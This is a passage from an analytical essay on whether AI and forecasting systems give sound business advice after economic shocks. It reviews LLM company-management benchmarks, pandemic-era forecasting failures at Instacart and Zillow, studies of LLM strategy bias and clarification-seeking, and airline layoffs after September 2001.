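The two most successful agents both made cuts. Astra repeatedly reduced its stock and unused capacity. Sol spent heavily on marketing and capacity to win sales, then reduced capacity as demand weakened. Unused capacity costs money without bringing in customers, whereas early development and advertising bring in future ones. These results are therefore consistent with those from the start-up simulator, where the model that saved money early did badly. A company after a shock usually has both kinds of spending, and the hard part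 is telling them apart. The hotel company's support team, for example, looks idle while the hotels are closed but is the reason the company's largest customer promised to renew.

Yan and colleagues point out that the fixed rule may not be the best one for this market, because they chose it in tests with nine companies but used it with eight. They also haven't checked whether the rankings would hold under different demand, delays or starting cash.

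### Whether newer models are closing the gap

The best evidence on progress comes from comparing older and newer models in the same simulator. Startup CEO-Bench tested five pairs of this kind.

| Older and newer model | Best final cash, older | Best final cash, newer | Average days survived, older | Average days survived, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,260 | $11,313,982 | 401 | 294 |
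| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | $70,620 | $2,399,209 | 414 | 378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 | $38,166 | $64,459 | 419 | 471 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash | $0 | $75,126 | 137 | 500 |
| GLM 5.1 and 5.2 | $0 | $54,327 | 156 | 377 |

In all five pairs, the newer model's best run beat the older model's. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, whose best runs improved most, survived fewer days on average than their predecessors. They may have taken bigger risks that sometimes succeeded, although three runs per model are too few to be sure. An executive choosing an adviser for a company that can fail only once should care at least as much about survival as about the best result.

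These results can also change between versions of the same study. In June, Chen and colleagues' project page listed GPT-5.5 as one of the three leading models. In the later version of the paper, GPT-5.5's best completed run ended with $33,260, though its cash had reached $6.58 million earlier.

In the two most recent studies, a fixed rule beat every model in Startup CEO-Bench, and three models beat a fixed rule in CEO Arena a few months later. The later results don't necessarily show that models improved, because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both. It lost to the rule and went bankrupt in two of three runs in Startup CEO-Bench, but beat the rule in CEO Arena with no bankruptcies in 24 runs. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the simulators, the rules or the software around the model.

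The rule in CEO Arena was probably easier to beat. Yan and colleagues chose it in 75 separate simulated worlds, so it wasn't fitted to the test seeds, and it lost money on average. Chen and colleagues' rule drew on both hindsight and inside information. Claude Sonnet 5 lost to the rule in both tests, so the easier rule didn't help every model.

Astra, the newer model, has only a small advantage over Sol. Its average score in CEO Arena is higher, but Sol gained slightly more when each model replaced the rule. Neither study compares Astra with Fable 5, which did best in the start-up simulator.

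According to a machine-written summary of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, the revised version of EnterpriseArena tests 23 models with four kinds of agent software. The simulated company survives in 15.4% of trials, close to the 16% in the first version. Because the new figure averages old and new models together, it doesn't show whether the newest ones improved.

These results also don't show how the newest models compare with executives. Startup CEO-Bench and CEO Arena had no human players, and the human results in EnterpriseArena come from two people. Beating a fixed rule is a useful minimum, because a company could run such a rule almost for free. But an executive who could do much better than the rule would gain nothing from a model that barely beats it.

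The results suggest that the best models of 2026 can sometimes keep a simulated company profitable as conditions change, although most models in the same tests could not. Their profits are still unreliable in the start-up simulator, and the evidence of reliable profits in CEO Arena comes from a single market design.

### Downturns, rivals and unprecedented events

Recessions and rivals' new products can ruin a company, but they are not unprecedented, and LLMs' training data includes many examples of both. In Startup CEO-Bench, the economy rises and falls in a wave with random noise, and the program draws rivals' improvements from fixed probability distributions, adjusted somewhat for how much the agent has improved its own product. Demand and costs in CEO Arena also follow programmed rules. EnterpriseArena includes economic data from the pandemic, but the data is disguised and appears too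 late to affect most of the runs that failed.

In the simulators, familiar signals also mostly keep the same meaning, whereas the border closures changed what it meant when a hotel stopped logging in. Customers in Startup CEO-Bench cancel when no plan is good enough for its price. The standard for "good enough" gradually rises, but the rule is the same on day 400 as on day 10, so an agent that learns it early can keep using it. The simulator has no customers who still like the product and can afford it but are legally barred from opening for business.

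Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not capture "black swan" events and that it leaves out extreme cases such as a complete market freeze, so good results in it would not show that an agent could handle a freeze. Poor results are somewhat more informative, because an agent that fails to check its bank balance in an ordinary downturn is unlikely to check it in a pandemic.

None of the 2026 studies tests layoffs after an unprecedented event. EnterpriseArena has no cuts of any kind. In Startup CEO-Bench, an agent can halve the development budget one week and restore it the next without the costs of dismissing and rehiring people. CEO Arena comes a little closer, because removing capacity takes about a week and adding it takes three to seven weeks. But its companies have no employees, and Yan and colleagues say they left out labour markets and financing.

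The agents also ran these companies alone. Someone who had read the bank statement would probably have caught GPT-5.4's mistake at a monthly meeting. Simulations without such a person may therefore make AI advice look more dangerous than it is for executives who check it.

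## How forecasting and pricing systems held up in the pandemic and later shocks

Many companies already relied on forecasting and pricing systems when the pandemic began. Their experience in 2020 and 2021 shows how real systems cope with an unprecedented event, rather than with a downturn that researchers programmed into a simulated company. Most of the systems were models fitted to past data, like the hotel company's planning system, rather than LLMs.

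In August 2020 the Bank of England asked 26 banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said their models had got worse. The sample was small, but the 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

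Bholat and colleagues blame data drift and concept drift, which roughly correspond to the changes in *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y* | *x*) in the hotel example. Unemployment was rising, and lenders were letting borrowers pause mortgage payments, which probably changed what a missed payment indicated about a borrower. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too, so avoiding machine learning would not have solved the problem.

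The survey didn't measure how much worse the models became, and it counted a bank with one failing model the same as a bank where most models failed. The banks were also answering their own regulator, which may have made them reluctant to admit problems. August 2020 was too early to judge many credit models, because few borrowers who had paused their payments would have defaulted yet. Half the banks nevertheless considered machine learning more important to their future than before the pandemic, and none considered it less important.

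### Groceries, electricity and vaccines

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop has an item in stock. Fortune (2020) reports that the model became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March 2020 and that a success rate fell from 93% to 61%, but does not make clear whether this rate is the share of predictions that were correct or the share of items that shoppers found. On either reading, the failure rate rose more than fivefold, from 7% to 39%.

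Other forecasts deteriorated less, and some did not deteriorate at all. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) examines forecasts of electricity demand made 24 hours ahead. In Florida and New York, the errors were larger in the four weeks after the stay-at-home orders than in the same weeks of 2019, but in California, the average error was considerably smaller in 2020 than in 2019.

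*Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) found that forecasts were significantly less accurate after the pandemic began, even though the models had more data to learn from. Most of the additional data reflected conditions that no longer held. The most detailed forecasts had the largest errors. A company deciding which teams to cut after a shock also needs detailed forecasts, which may be much less reliable than its forecast of total sales.

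The choice of error measure can also make a shock look harmless. In *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023), the largest percentage errors for a delivery platform fell from 80% before the pandemic to 45% afterwards. The measure counts any forecast above zero as a 100% error if no orders arrive, and hardly anyone ordered in the morning before the pandemic. Once people began to do so, this problem largely disappeared.

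### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. To decide how much to pay for a home, it had to forecast what the home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow (2021) said on its third-quarter earnings call that it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

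In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow earned 5.76% on homes by its own measure. By November it expected to lose 5–7% in the fourth quarter. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, said its forecasts had not kept up with the rapid rise in home prices early in the year. Price growth then slowed sharply, and Zillow had agreed to pay more for homes than it could expect to sell them for. Its forecasts therefore failed without a crash in home prices. Part of the second-quarter profit probably also came from forecasting errors that happened to favour Zillow.

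Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, because it had paid too much. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, according to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the American financial regulator.

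Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts on 18 October 2021, and on 2 November its board decided to close the home-buying service. The company said it would cut about 25% of its workforce, or roughly 1,600 of more than 6,400 people. The layoffs followed from the failure of a business that depended on an algorithm's forecasts, but nothing in the annual report suggests that an AI recommended the cuts.

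Zillow's model was fairly accurate at estimating what a home was worth at the time. Its median error for homes listed for sale was 2.65%, according to the annual report. But an accurate estimate of today's price doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for six months later, and errors in such forecasts tend to go in the same direction across homes. If the error on each home had a standard deviation of 10% and was independent of the others, the average error over 9,680 homes would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1% (10 ÷ √9,680). But if the forecast of growth in the whole market is five percentage points too high, Zillow overpays for almost every home, and buying more homes increases the loss.

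### Model error or a decision to buy faster

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, mainly blamed unpredictable prices. Inman's *zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over ibuyer fallout* (2021) quotes him as saying that the company's "observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible". But he also said that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. He would not accept the risk of running the home-buying service at 10 or 20 times its size, the scale he thought it would need to offer sellers a competitive price. The annual report adds that Zillow couldn't renovate homes quickly enough, so it held them for longer.

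Investors suing Zillow give a different account, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2024) summarises. They allege that Zillow was falling behind competitors and started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster. Managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow paid contractors less and gave them smaller jobs, that many contractors then turned work down, and that unrenovated homes piled up.

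If Zillow would have broken even at the algorithm's price, paying 7% more would have caused a loss about as large as the one Barton expected in the fourth quarter. But 7% was the largest alleged increase, and the average may have been much smaller. Raising offers may have been sensible in the spring, when the forecasts were too low. Once price growth slowed, the same increase would have added to the losses.

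Both accounts could be partly true. Parker said management decided to buy faster because of the strong first quarter. If that quarter looked strong partly because homes had sold for more than forecast, a forecasting error contributed to that decision. But managers still chose to expand, and the forecasts did not require them to buy thousands of homes before they could renovate the ones they had.

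The courts haven't decided whether Zillow misled its investors. Shearman's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* reports that the judge considered Zillow's statements about its algorithm potentially misleading because people had allegedly been changing the prices. That ruling let the case continue without testing the allegations. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that lets the investors sue as a group, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal foundation that had supported Zillow's appeal. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date.

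### What the repairs cost

The simplest way to correct a forecast after a shock is to use only recent data. Suppose a firm forecasts next week's orders by averaging recent weeks' orders. Orders normally average 100 a week and vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10. Then borders close and the average falls to 60. The table compares a forecast based on the last four weeks with one based on the last 26, ignoring random variation after the fall.

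| | 4-week window | 26-week window |
|---|---|---|
| Typical random error in ordinary times | 5 | 2 |
| Forecast one week after the fall | 90 | 98 |
| Forecast four weeks after | 60 | 94 |
| Forecast 13 weeks after | 60 | 80 |

A shorter window increases the random error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of weeks. But the four-week forecast adjusts fully within a month, while the 26-week forecast is still a third too high after three months.

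In ordinary times, though, random variation pushes the four-week forecast more than 5% below the true average about one week in six. A manager who cut staff whenever that happened would often cut them for no reason. The 26-week forecast is that low less than 1% of the time.

A firm can also retrain its model more often on the latest data. This takes computing time and testing, and it works only if the firm quickly learns whether its predictions were right. Instacart knows within hours whether a shopper found an item, but a bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower will default. Retraining a credit model every week in April 2020 would therefore have added very little information.

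Instacart also started running its availability model twice as often, so its predictions used fresher stock data. It built a tool that let retailers report limits on how many of an item each customer could buy. A model could eventually have inferred these limits from failed orders, but asking the retailers was faster. The company later replaced the availability model, which had been running every two to four hours, with one that makes predictions in real time.

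The Bank of England recommended monitoring models continuously instead of relying on tests at fixed times. Monitoring can alert a firm that its forecasts have failed, though it doesn't provide better ones.

Outside indicators, such as infection figures, can show a change before it appears in a firm's sales, but their relationship to sales can also change. *DemandLens* (2025), which describes a system for forecasting product sales, reports that COVID-19 deaths were a better guide to demand than case counts during the first lockdowns. Case counts became more useful later, as people reacted less to the death figures. The link between these figures and demand also seemed stronger in places that enforced lockdowns strictly, though this finding comes from conversations with companies. A firm that added deaths to its model in April 2020 would have had to keep checking whether they still predicted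 demand.

*Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (2020) proposes another way to correct forecasts: estimate how much similar earlier shocks moved other series, combine those effects and add the result to the ordinary forecast. For example, if three earlier border closures had reduced bookings by 20%, 30% and 40%, a simple average would lower the forecast by 30%. The method lets a firm respond before it has much data of its own. But someone has to decide which shocks count as similar, and for a truly unprecedented event there may be none.

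People can also adjust forecasts by hand, as Zillow's managers allegedly did with prices. This is the fastest way to include a fact the model lacks, such as a new law. But it takes too much work for a company like Instacart, whose retail partners have more than 25,000 shops. An adjustment that was right in March may also still be in place in September, when it no longer applies.

### General-purpose forecasting models

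Newer forecasting models may need less repair. Developers train them on large collections of data from many fields, so they can forecast a new series without further training. They resemble LLMs in this respect, but work with time series instead of text.

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) tested several general-purpose forecasting models on economic growth figures that included the pandemic. Errors rose for all the models between 2020 and 2022 and doubled in some cases. Chronos and Moirai performed best, while TimeGPT-1 did poorly. The simplest method, which assumes that the next figure will equal the last one, fell to the bottom of the rankings. Older statistical methods also did poorly on national output, but did better on industries such as farming, where the swings were milder.

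This suggests that a good general-purpose model may lose less accuracy in a shock than simpler methods. But the period contains only 12 quarters, and national output is easier to forecast than one firm's sales. The models also came out after the pandemic began, so their training data may include series that show what happened next, which a finance chief in March 2020 could not have had.

The tariff changes of 2025 would be a fairer test for a model trained only on earlier data. They also differ from the pandemic because their effect on a firm depends on what a government decides next. In April 2025 the United States announced steep tariffs on most of its trading partners, and a week later it paused many of them for 90 days. A planning system with a short data window could have treated a rush of orders placed before the tariffs as lasting growth. Even a model that measured the rush perfectly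 could not have predicted from sales data whether the pause would last.

### When a bad forecast does harm

Some forecasting errors don't change the decision. In the layoff example, cutting jobs now is the best choice whenever the probability of a long slump is above 69%. If a system estimates that probability at 95% when a better estimate would be 75%, it still recommends the right action. A smaller error, such as estimating 75% instead of 65%, would lead it to recommend dismissing 300 people when the firm should wait.

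A wrong decision also does less damage if the firm can reverse it. When Instacart wrongly predicted that a shop had flour, a customer went without it that day, and the company could correct the next prediction. Zillow's mistake was harder to correct because the company had already contracted to buy more homes when it closed the service. It expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on those purchases.

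Zillow had been more cautious in early 2020, when nobody knew what would happen to the housing market. It stopped buying homes, partly because of public health orders, and paused most of its advertising and its hiring for less important jobs. It resumed buying in all its markets by early August and increased hiring and advertising as its finances improved. The pauses left Zillow with fewer homes to sell later that year, but they didn't require an accurate forecast of home prices.

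After a shock, a planning system might recommend both freezing hiring and dismissing 300 people. A rough forecast is enough to justify the freeze, because the firm can lift it a month later. But the dismissed employees may not come back, so justifying the dismissals takes a sufficiently accurate forecast of the next year or two.

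## Whether supplying more context improves the advice

If an LLM gives bad advice only because it lacks facts, the user can easily fix this by supplying them. The hotel company's finance chief can type in the customer's promise and the hint about wage subsidies, then ask again. But if the LLM already had those facts and didn't use them, repeating them may change nothing. She also can't supply facts that nobody knows, such as when the borders will reopen.

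### The same advice for different companies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested whether LLMs fit their advice to the company. They asked seven leading LLMs to choose between two opposed strategies, and varied both the company and the wording of the question. The models included GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers ran 15,000 simulations, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. That would be about 300 for each model on each choice. A summary by a German university, University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, lists the seven choices:

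- explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths
- centralise or decentralise
- aim for the short term or the long term
- compete or collaborate
- make radical or incremental changes
- offer something distinctive or sell a standard product cheaply
- automate work or use technology to augment workers

The models mostly chose distinctive products, a long-term focus and augmenting workers, whatever the company, although Romasanta and colleagues had expected the answers to vary. The models clearly differed from one another only on whether to explore or exploit.

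Changing the prompt made little difference. Rogelberg reports that the models often kept the same strong preference when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons. Detailed company descriptions reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen. A marketing newsletter, Weekly AI Marketing Brief, puts the reduction at about 11% but doesn't explain whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the original share. Either way, an LLM that recommended the long term in 90% of cases would still do so in about 80%.

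Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' training text, in which "augmentation", for example, has pleasant associations and "commoditisation" has unpleasant ones. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, similarly argues that both the good and the bad performance of LLMs comes from their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data.

Uniform advice is not necessarily wrong, though. Most companies may do better to prioritize the long term, and knowing that a firm is a start-up or a conglomerate isn't enough to decide whether it should. To show that an LLM ignored a fact, researchers need a case in which the fact should change the answer, as the phone calls should in the layoff example. The published accounts of the study don't show that the added details should have changed the advice, so some of them may have been irrelevant.

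The forced choice may also have exaggerated the bias, since the models often chose both strategies when they were allowed to. Romasanta and colleagues warn that such hybrids can leave a company without a clear priority. After a shock, however, a middle course can be best, as waiting often was in the layoff example.

### Leaning towards cuts or away from them

The LLMs in this study tended to favour the long term and to recommend keeping employees and giving them better tools. An executive who asks one of them about layoffs may therefore be advised to cut too few jobs. Critics of AI advice usually worry about the opposite error, recommending layoffs too readily, which is what an optimiser with an incomplete objective does.

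This is an inference, since none of the seven choices was about layoffs. "Augment or automate" is about new technology rather than a fall in demand, and an LLM could also defend a layoff as good for the company in the long term. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI advice always favours cuts.

Suppose two firms each consult a planning system that maximises cash after six months and an LLM that always recommends the long term. One firm has two years of cash and good reason to expect a short slump, so it should keep its staff for now. The other will soon run out of cash, so waiting would only delay the layoffs and make them more expensive. The planning system recommends layoffs to both firms and the LLM recommends that both keep everyone, so each is right about one firm without having taken its situation into account. An executive who consults both might conclude from their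 disagreement that her decision is a close one, when they disagree only because they have different defaults.

The University of Duisburg-Essen reports that the LLMs recommended long-term strategies even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. If so, this bias toward long-term strategies is most dangerous for a firm running out of cash. One suggested remedy is to ask the LLM for the strongest case for the less fashionable option. This gives the executive arguments she might not otherwise have seen, but she still has to decide which side is right.

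### Conflicting advice from four executives

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests more clearly whether LLMs use the facts they have. In its Five-executive CEO-Bench, an LLM plays a chief executive who moves capital between a company's business units. The prompt contains the state of the company and its units, the limits on what the LLM can move, its past decisions, and conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom knows something the others don't. Because all of this is in the prompt, missing information can't explain why an LLM overlooks any of it.

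Dai and colleagues tested five models on 13 scenarios, with one run for each. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, although the researchers describe them as frontier LLMs. A program scored the plans out of 100 against ranges the researchers had set in advance.

| | Weighing the advisers | Boldness | Use of history | Validity | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 27B | 78 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 13 of 13 |
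| GPT-OSS-20B | 81 | 68 | 74 | 91 | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen-Plus | 74 | 61 | 67 | 86 | 12 of 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 11 of 13 |
| Nemotron 9B | 66 | 58 | 62 | 79 | 11 of 13 |

Of the 65 plans, 60 were valid, meaning they obeyed the company's hard limits, such as the requirement to add as much capital as they removed. Every model scored worst on boldness, which measures whether a plan moved the right amount of capital for the company's situation. Across all the models, 21 plans moved too little capital, 13 sent it to the wrong units and 10 conflicted with earlier decisions.

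Dai and colleagues describe three typical failures. Some models adopted one adviser's view and treated the others as secondary. When the signals were unclear, models tended to move too little capital. Some also treated each round as a new problem, even though they had the record of past decisions. For example, they funded a unit, cut it and then funded it again.

Dai and colleagues scored Gemma and GPT-OSS highest both for weighing the advisers and for boldness, and neither was too timid more often than the other three models. These scores don't support their further conclusion that models which engage more deeply with the advisers act less decisively.

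The two scenarios described in detail show how much the results depend on the scoring. In the first, a company with about eight months of cash considers investing in a fast-growing platform. In the second, a company has increased its funding of a fast-growing unit over several rounds, and then a shock reduces the unit's market by 35%.

| | Platform: capital moved | Score | After the shock: capital moved | Score |
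|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Nemotron 9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |

In the platform scenario, Claude 3.5 Haiku's recommendation followed the marketing chief's proposal to move 20–25%, despite the finance chief's warning about loan terms and the technology chief's warning that the platform could absorb only 6 percentage points until it had more infrastructure. Haiku appears to have ignored facts in the prompt, although Gemma seems to have broken the same 6-point limit by moving 14%, and it scored 82.

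After the shock, Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the capital, on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential. The other models cut the unit's funding, and models scored higher the more capital they moved. This scoring is reasonable if the market has shrunk permanently. In the first month of a real shock, nobody knows whether it has, and if demand returned within six months, Haiku might have made the best choice. The scenario therefore tests whether an LLM responds to a clear signal, but not whether it can tell a lasting fall in demand from a temporary one.

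The belief that companies should move capital boldly rests partly on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, which Dai and colleagues cite. The analysis found that firms that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created more value. But successful firms may have more good places to invest, and results over a decade are a poor guide to the weeks after a shock.

### Mistakes when nothing is missing

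A standard puzzle about ordering stock provides some of the clearest evidence that missing context is only part of the problem. A newspaper seller buys papers for $4 each, sells them for $10 and throws away any left over. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each missed sale costs the seller $6 of profit and each leftover paper costs $4, so the best order is 60 papers, enough to cover demand 60% of the time (6 ÷ (6 + 4)). If the papers cost $8 each, the best order falls to 20.

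People tend to order too little stock when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. They also chase demand, such as by ordering less after a slow day even though the odds haven't changed. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) reports that leading LLMs made the same ordering mistakes and chased demand considerably more than people did. The paper suggests that structured, rule-based prompts would make the advice more reliable, so how an executive poses the question may matter as much as the facts she includes.

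A firm deciding how many support staff to keep before it knows next year's demand has a similar problem, with idle staff in place of unsold papers. An LLM that chases demand would recommend deeper cuts after each bad month, the opposite of the lean towards the long term. After a real shock, though, a bad month may be a sign of lower demand to come, so some chasing would be right.

LLMs can also react too little to new evidence. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) studies tasks in which an LLM repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Small accidental preferences at the start tended to persist, and new evidence did little to change them. The order of items in the prompt also affected the choices. An executive can easily check for this order effect by asking once with "keep everyone" listed before "dismiss 300 people" and again with the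 order reversed.

### What filling the gaps changed

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested the effect of supplying missing context. They wrote 30 management problems with three gaps in each, such as a vague target or a conflict between a goal and a rule. Three management scholars then answered questions that an LLM had written about the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave advice on each problem with all three gaps unresolved, with one unresolved and with none unresolved.

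The advice improved when the scholars filled in the missing context. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded it, and the average score for respecting the problem's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5. Scores for reasoning and for whether an executive would agree also rose. Part of the gain is almost automatic, because an LLM can hardly respect a constraint that nobody has stated. Claude also graded lower than managers did. On a sample of ten, its average score for respecting constraints was 3.20, compared with 4.66 from 16 practising managers, so managers might have noticed less of an improvement.

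Advice can score higher without leading to a different decision. In the example Ozturk Birim and colleagues published, a company must decide how to launch an AI companion to which test users have become emotionally attached. Gemini recommended limits and warnings to protect users even before the researchers supplied the missing context. With that context, it gave firmer reasons and added a 30-day deadline, but an executive would have taken the same action.

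More worryingly, supplying the missing facts had no measurable effect on the scores for how easily a manager could act on the advice. A finance chief who receives a clear, detailed plan for dismissing 300 people therefore can't tell from its clarity whether the LLM had the facts it needed.

Extra context can also be wrong. Ozturk Birim and colleagues inserted flawed premises into three problems and gave them to four LLMs. In one problem, a company had to convert half of its bottle customers to a new product while keeping bottle sales at 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected, GPT-5.1 noticed the contradiction but tried to work around it, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted it. Another problem defined broad adoption of a global product as 100 users in the first month, and only Claude objected. One problem for each kind of flaw is too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that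 if an executive presents a guess such as "demand will be back by spring" as fact, an LLM may build its plan on that guess.

### Whether LLMs ask for what they lack

An executive under pressure won't think of everything, so it would help if the LLM asked for missing context. The models Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested identified 83–96% of the gaps when told to look for them, but guessing at random would have scored 75% on average. This is because each problem contained three of four possible types of gap, and the models had to name exactly three.

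Without such an instruction, LLMs seldom ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten LLMs 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also flagged many clear ones. When asked only to answer, the models nearly always did. Even those that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

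Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models' answers more accurate but made the models even less likely to ask questions. Uploading a hundred pages of accounts might therefore make an LLM less likely to ask an executive what customers said by phone. However, the models tested were old, and answering trivia questions is very different from deciding on layoffs.

Newer models do little better. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial AI assistant and removed information to make two versions of each. In one version the purpose was unclear, and in the other most of the details were missing too. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered with a question.

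| | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Prompting an LLM to ask questions makes it ask more often, but not much more selectively. With a prompt that encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked them in response to 38% of the requests with an unclear purpose, 47% of the vaguest requests, and 43% of the requests that were already complete. Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model by rewarding questions that uncovered missing information. The trained model asked questions in response to roughly 90% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones, and its final answers covered more of what users wanted. However, the simulated users always cooperated, while a real executive may not know the answer or may not want to share it.

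A model can also notice that information is missing without asking a useful question about it. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal consultations in Chinese civil cases, a specialised legal model was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general LLMs at asking about them. The researchers required models to ask a question because they might otherwise have gone straight to a verdict. An LLM would make the same mistake if it advised an executive to dismiss 300 people without first asking about the missing context.

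Supplying the facts one at a time as the LLM asks for them can make its advice less accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laban and others in which accuracy fell by 39% when instructions arrived in fragments. After a long exchange, an executive may get better advice by putting everything into one fresh prompt.

### Facts that nobody has

None of these studies is a good test of what an LLM does when nobody knows the missing fact. In the AI companion problem, the launch depended on the outcome of a future safety summit. The LLM's question was about that outcome, and the revised problem included the line "intelligence confirms impending regulations". This made the problem easier by removing the uncertainty, which no executive can do in a pandemic.

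In the other studies, the information the LLM needs always exists. Zhang and colleagues' simulated users hold the missing details, and Dai and colleagues' scenarios state how far the market has fallen. Good results in such tests would show that an LLM can find and use existing facts, but not that it can recognise when a question has no answer and stop asking or guessing.

If the finance chief asks when the borders will reopen, an LLM may well give her a date and a plan that depends on it. As with the planning system, she would learn more by asking what it would be best to do if the closure is short and if it is long.

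## Whether cutting staff and investment after a shock is a mistake

An AI that recommends layoffs after a shock gives bad advice only if layoffs are the wrong response. The evidence on whether they are comes from studies of decisions made by company managers after the attacks of September 2001, in ordinary recessions and in the pandemic. These studies help to show what a good recommendation depends on, but they can't show what an AI would have recommended.

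### Airlines after September 2001

US airlines began cutting jobs within days of the September 11 attacks. Continental announced 12,000 job cuts on 15 September, and United and American followed with 20,000 each, according to Dollars & Sense's *September 11 and the Restructuring of the Airline Industry*. Cleveland Scene counted 80,000 layoffs announced across the industry within ten days. Southwest was reportedly losing millions of dollars a day but laid off nobody. Aviation Strategy's *Southwest* (2002) notes that the airline froze its headcount instead.

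Gittell, Cameron and colleagues (2006), in *Relationships, layoffs, and organizational resilience*, followed large US airlines for four years after the September 11 attacks. They concluded that the layoffs slowed recovery, although managers had intended them to speed it up.

People who think cutting staff after a shock is a mistake rely mainly on rank correlations, across ten airlines, between the share of staff laid off and share-price recovery. A correlation of −1 would mean that airlines that laid off a larger share of staff always recovered less. Gittell (2006), in *The Southwest Airlines Way*, reports −0.87 after one year, −0.39 after two, −0.65 after three and −0.83 after four. With only ten airlines, the second-year figure could easily be chance.

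An earlier version of the study covered three years and ranked the airlines as follows.

| | Staff laid off | Debt (1 = lowest) | Cash (1 = strongest) | Share-price recovery (1 = fastest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alaska | 0% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Delta | 3% | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| American | 12% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| America West | 16% | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Continental | 18% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Northwest | 18% | 9 | 3 | 4 |
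| American Trans Air | 20% | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| United | 20% | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| US Airways | 25% | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Delta laid off very few people and still recovered slowly. America West laid off 16% and recovered faster than every airline except the two that cut nobody, perhaps because it had little debt.

Debt alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose two airlines are each worth $10 billion, but one owes $2 billion and the other $8 billion, leaving their shareholders with $8 billion and $2 billion respectively. If the attacks reduce each airline's value by $1 billion, the first airline's shares lose an eighth of their value and the second's lose half. The second airline's shares must then double to return to their old price, even if neither airline dismissed anyone.

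The airlines with the most debt also tended to cut the most staff. With a rank correlation of 0.80 between debt and layoffs, ten airlines are too few to separate their effects. Gittell and her colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, reporting that layoffs were strongly correlated with lacking financial reserves and a viable business model before the attacks.

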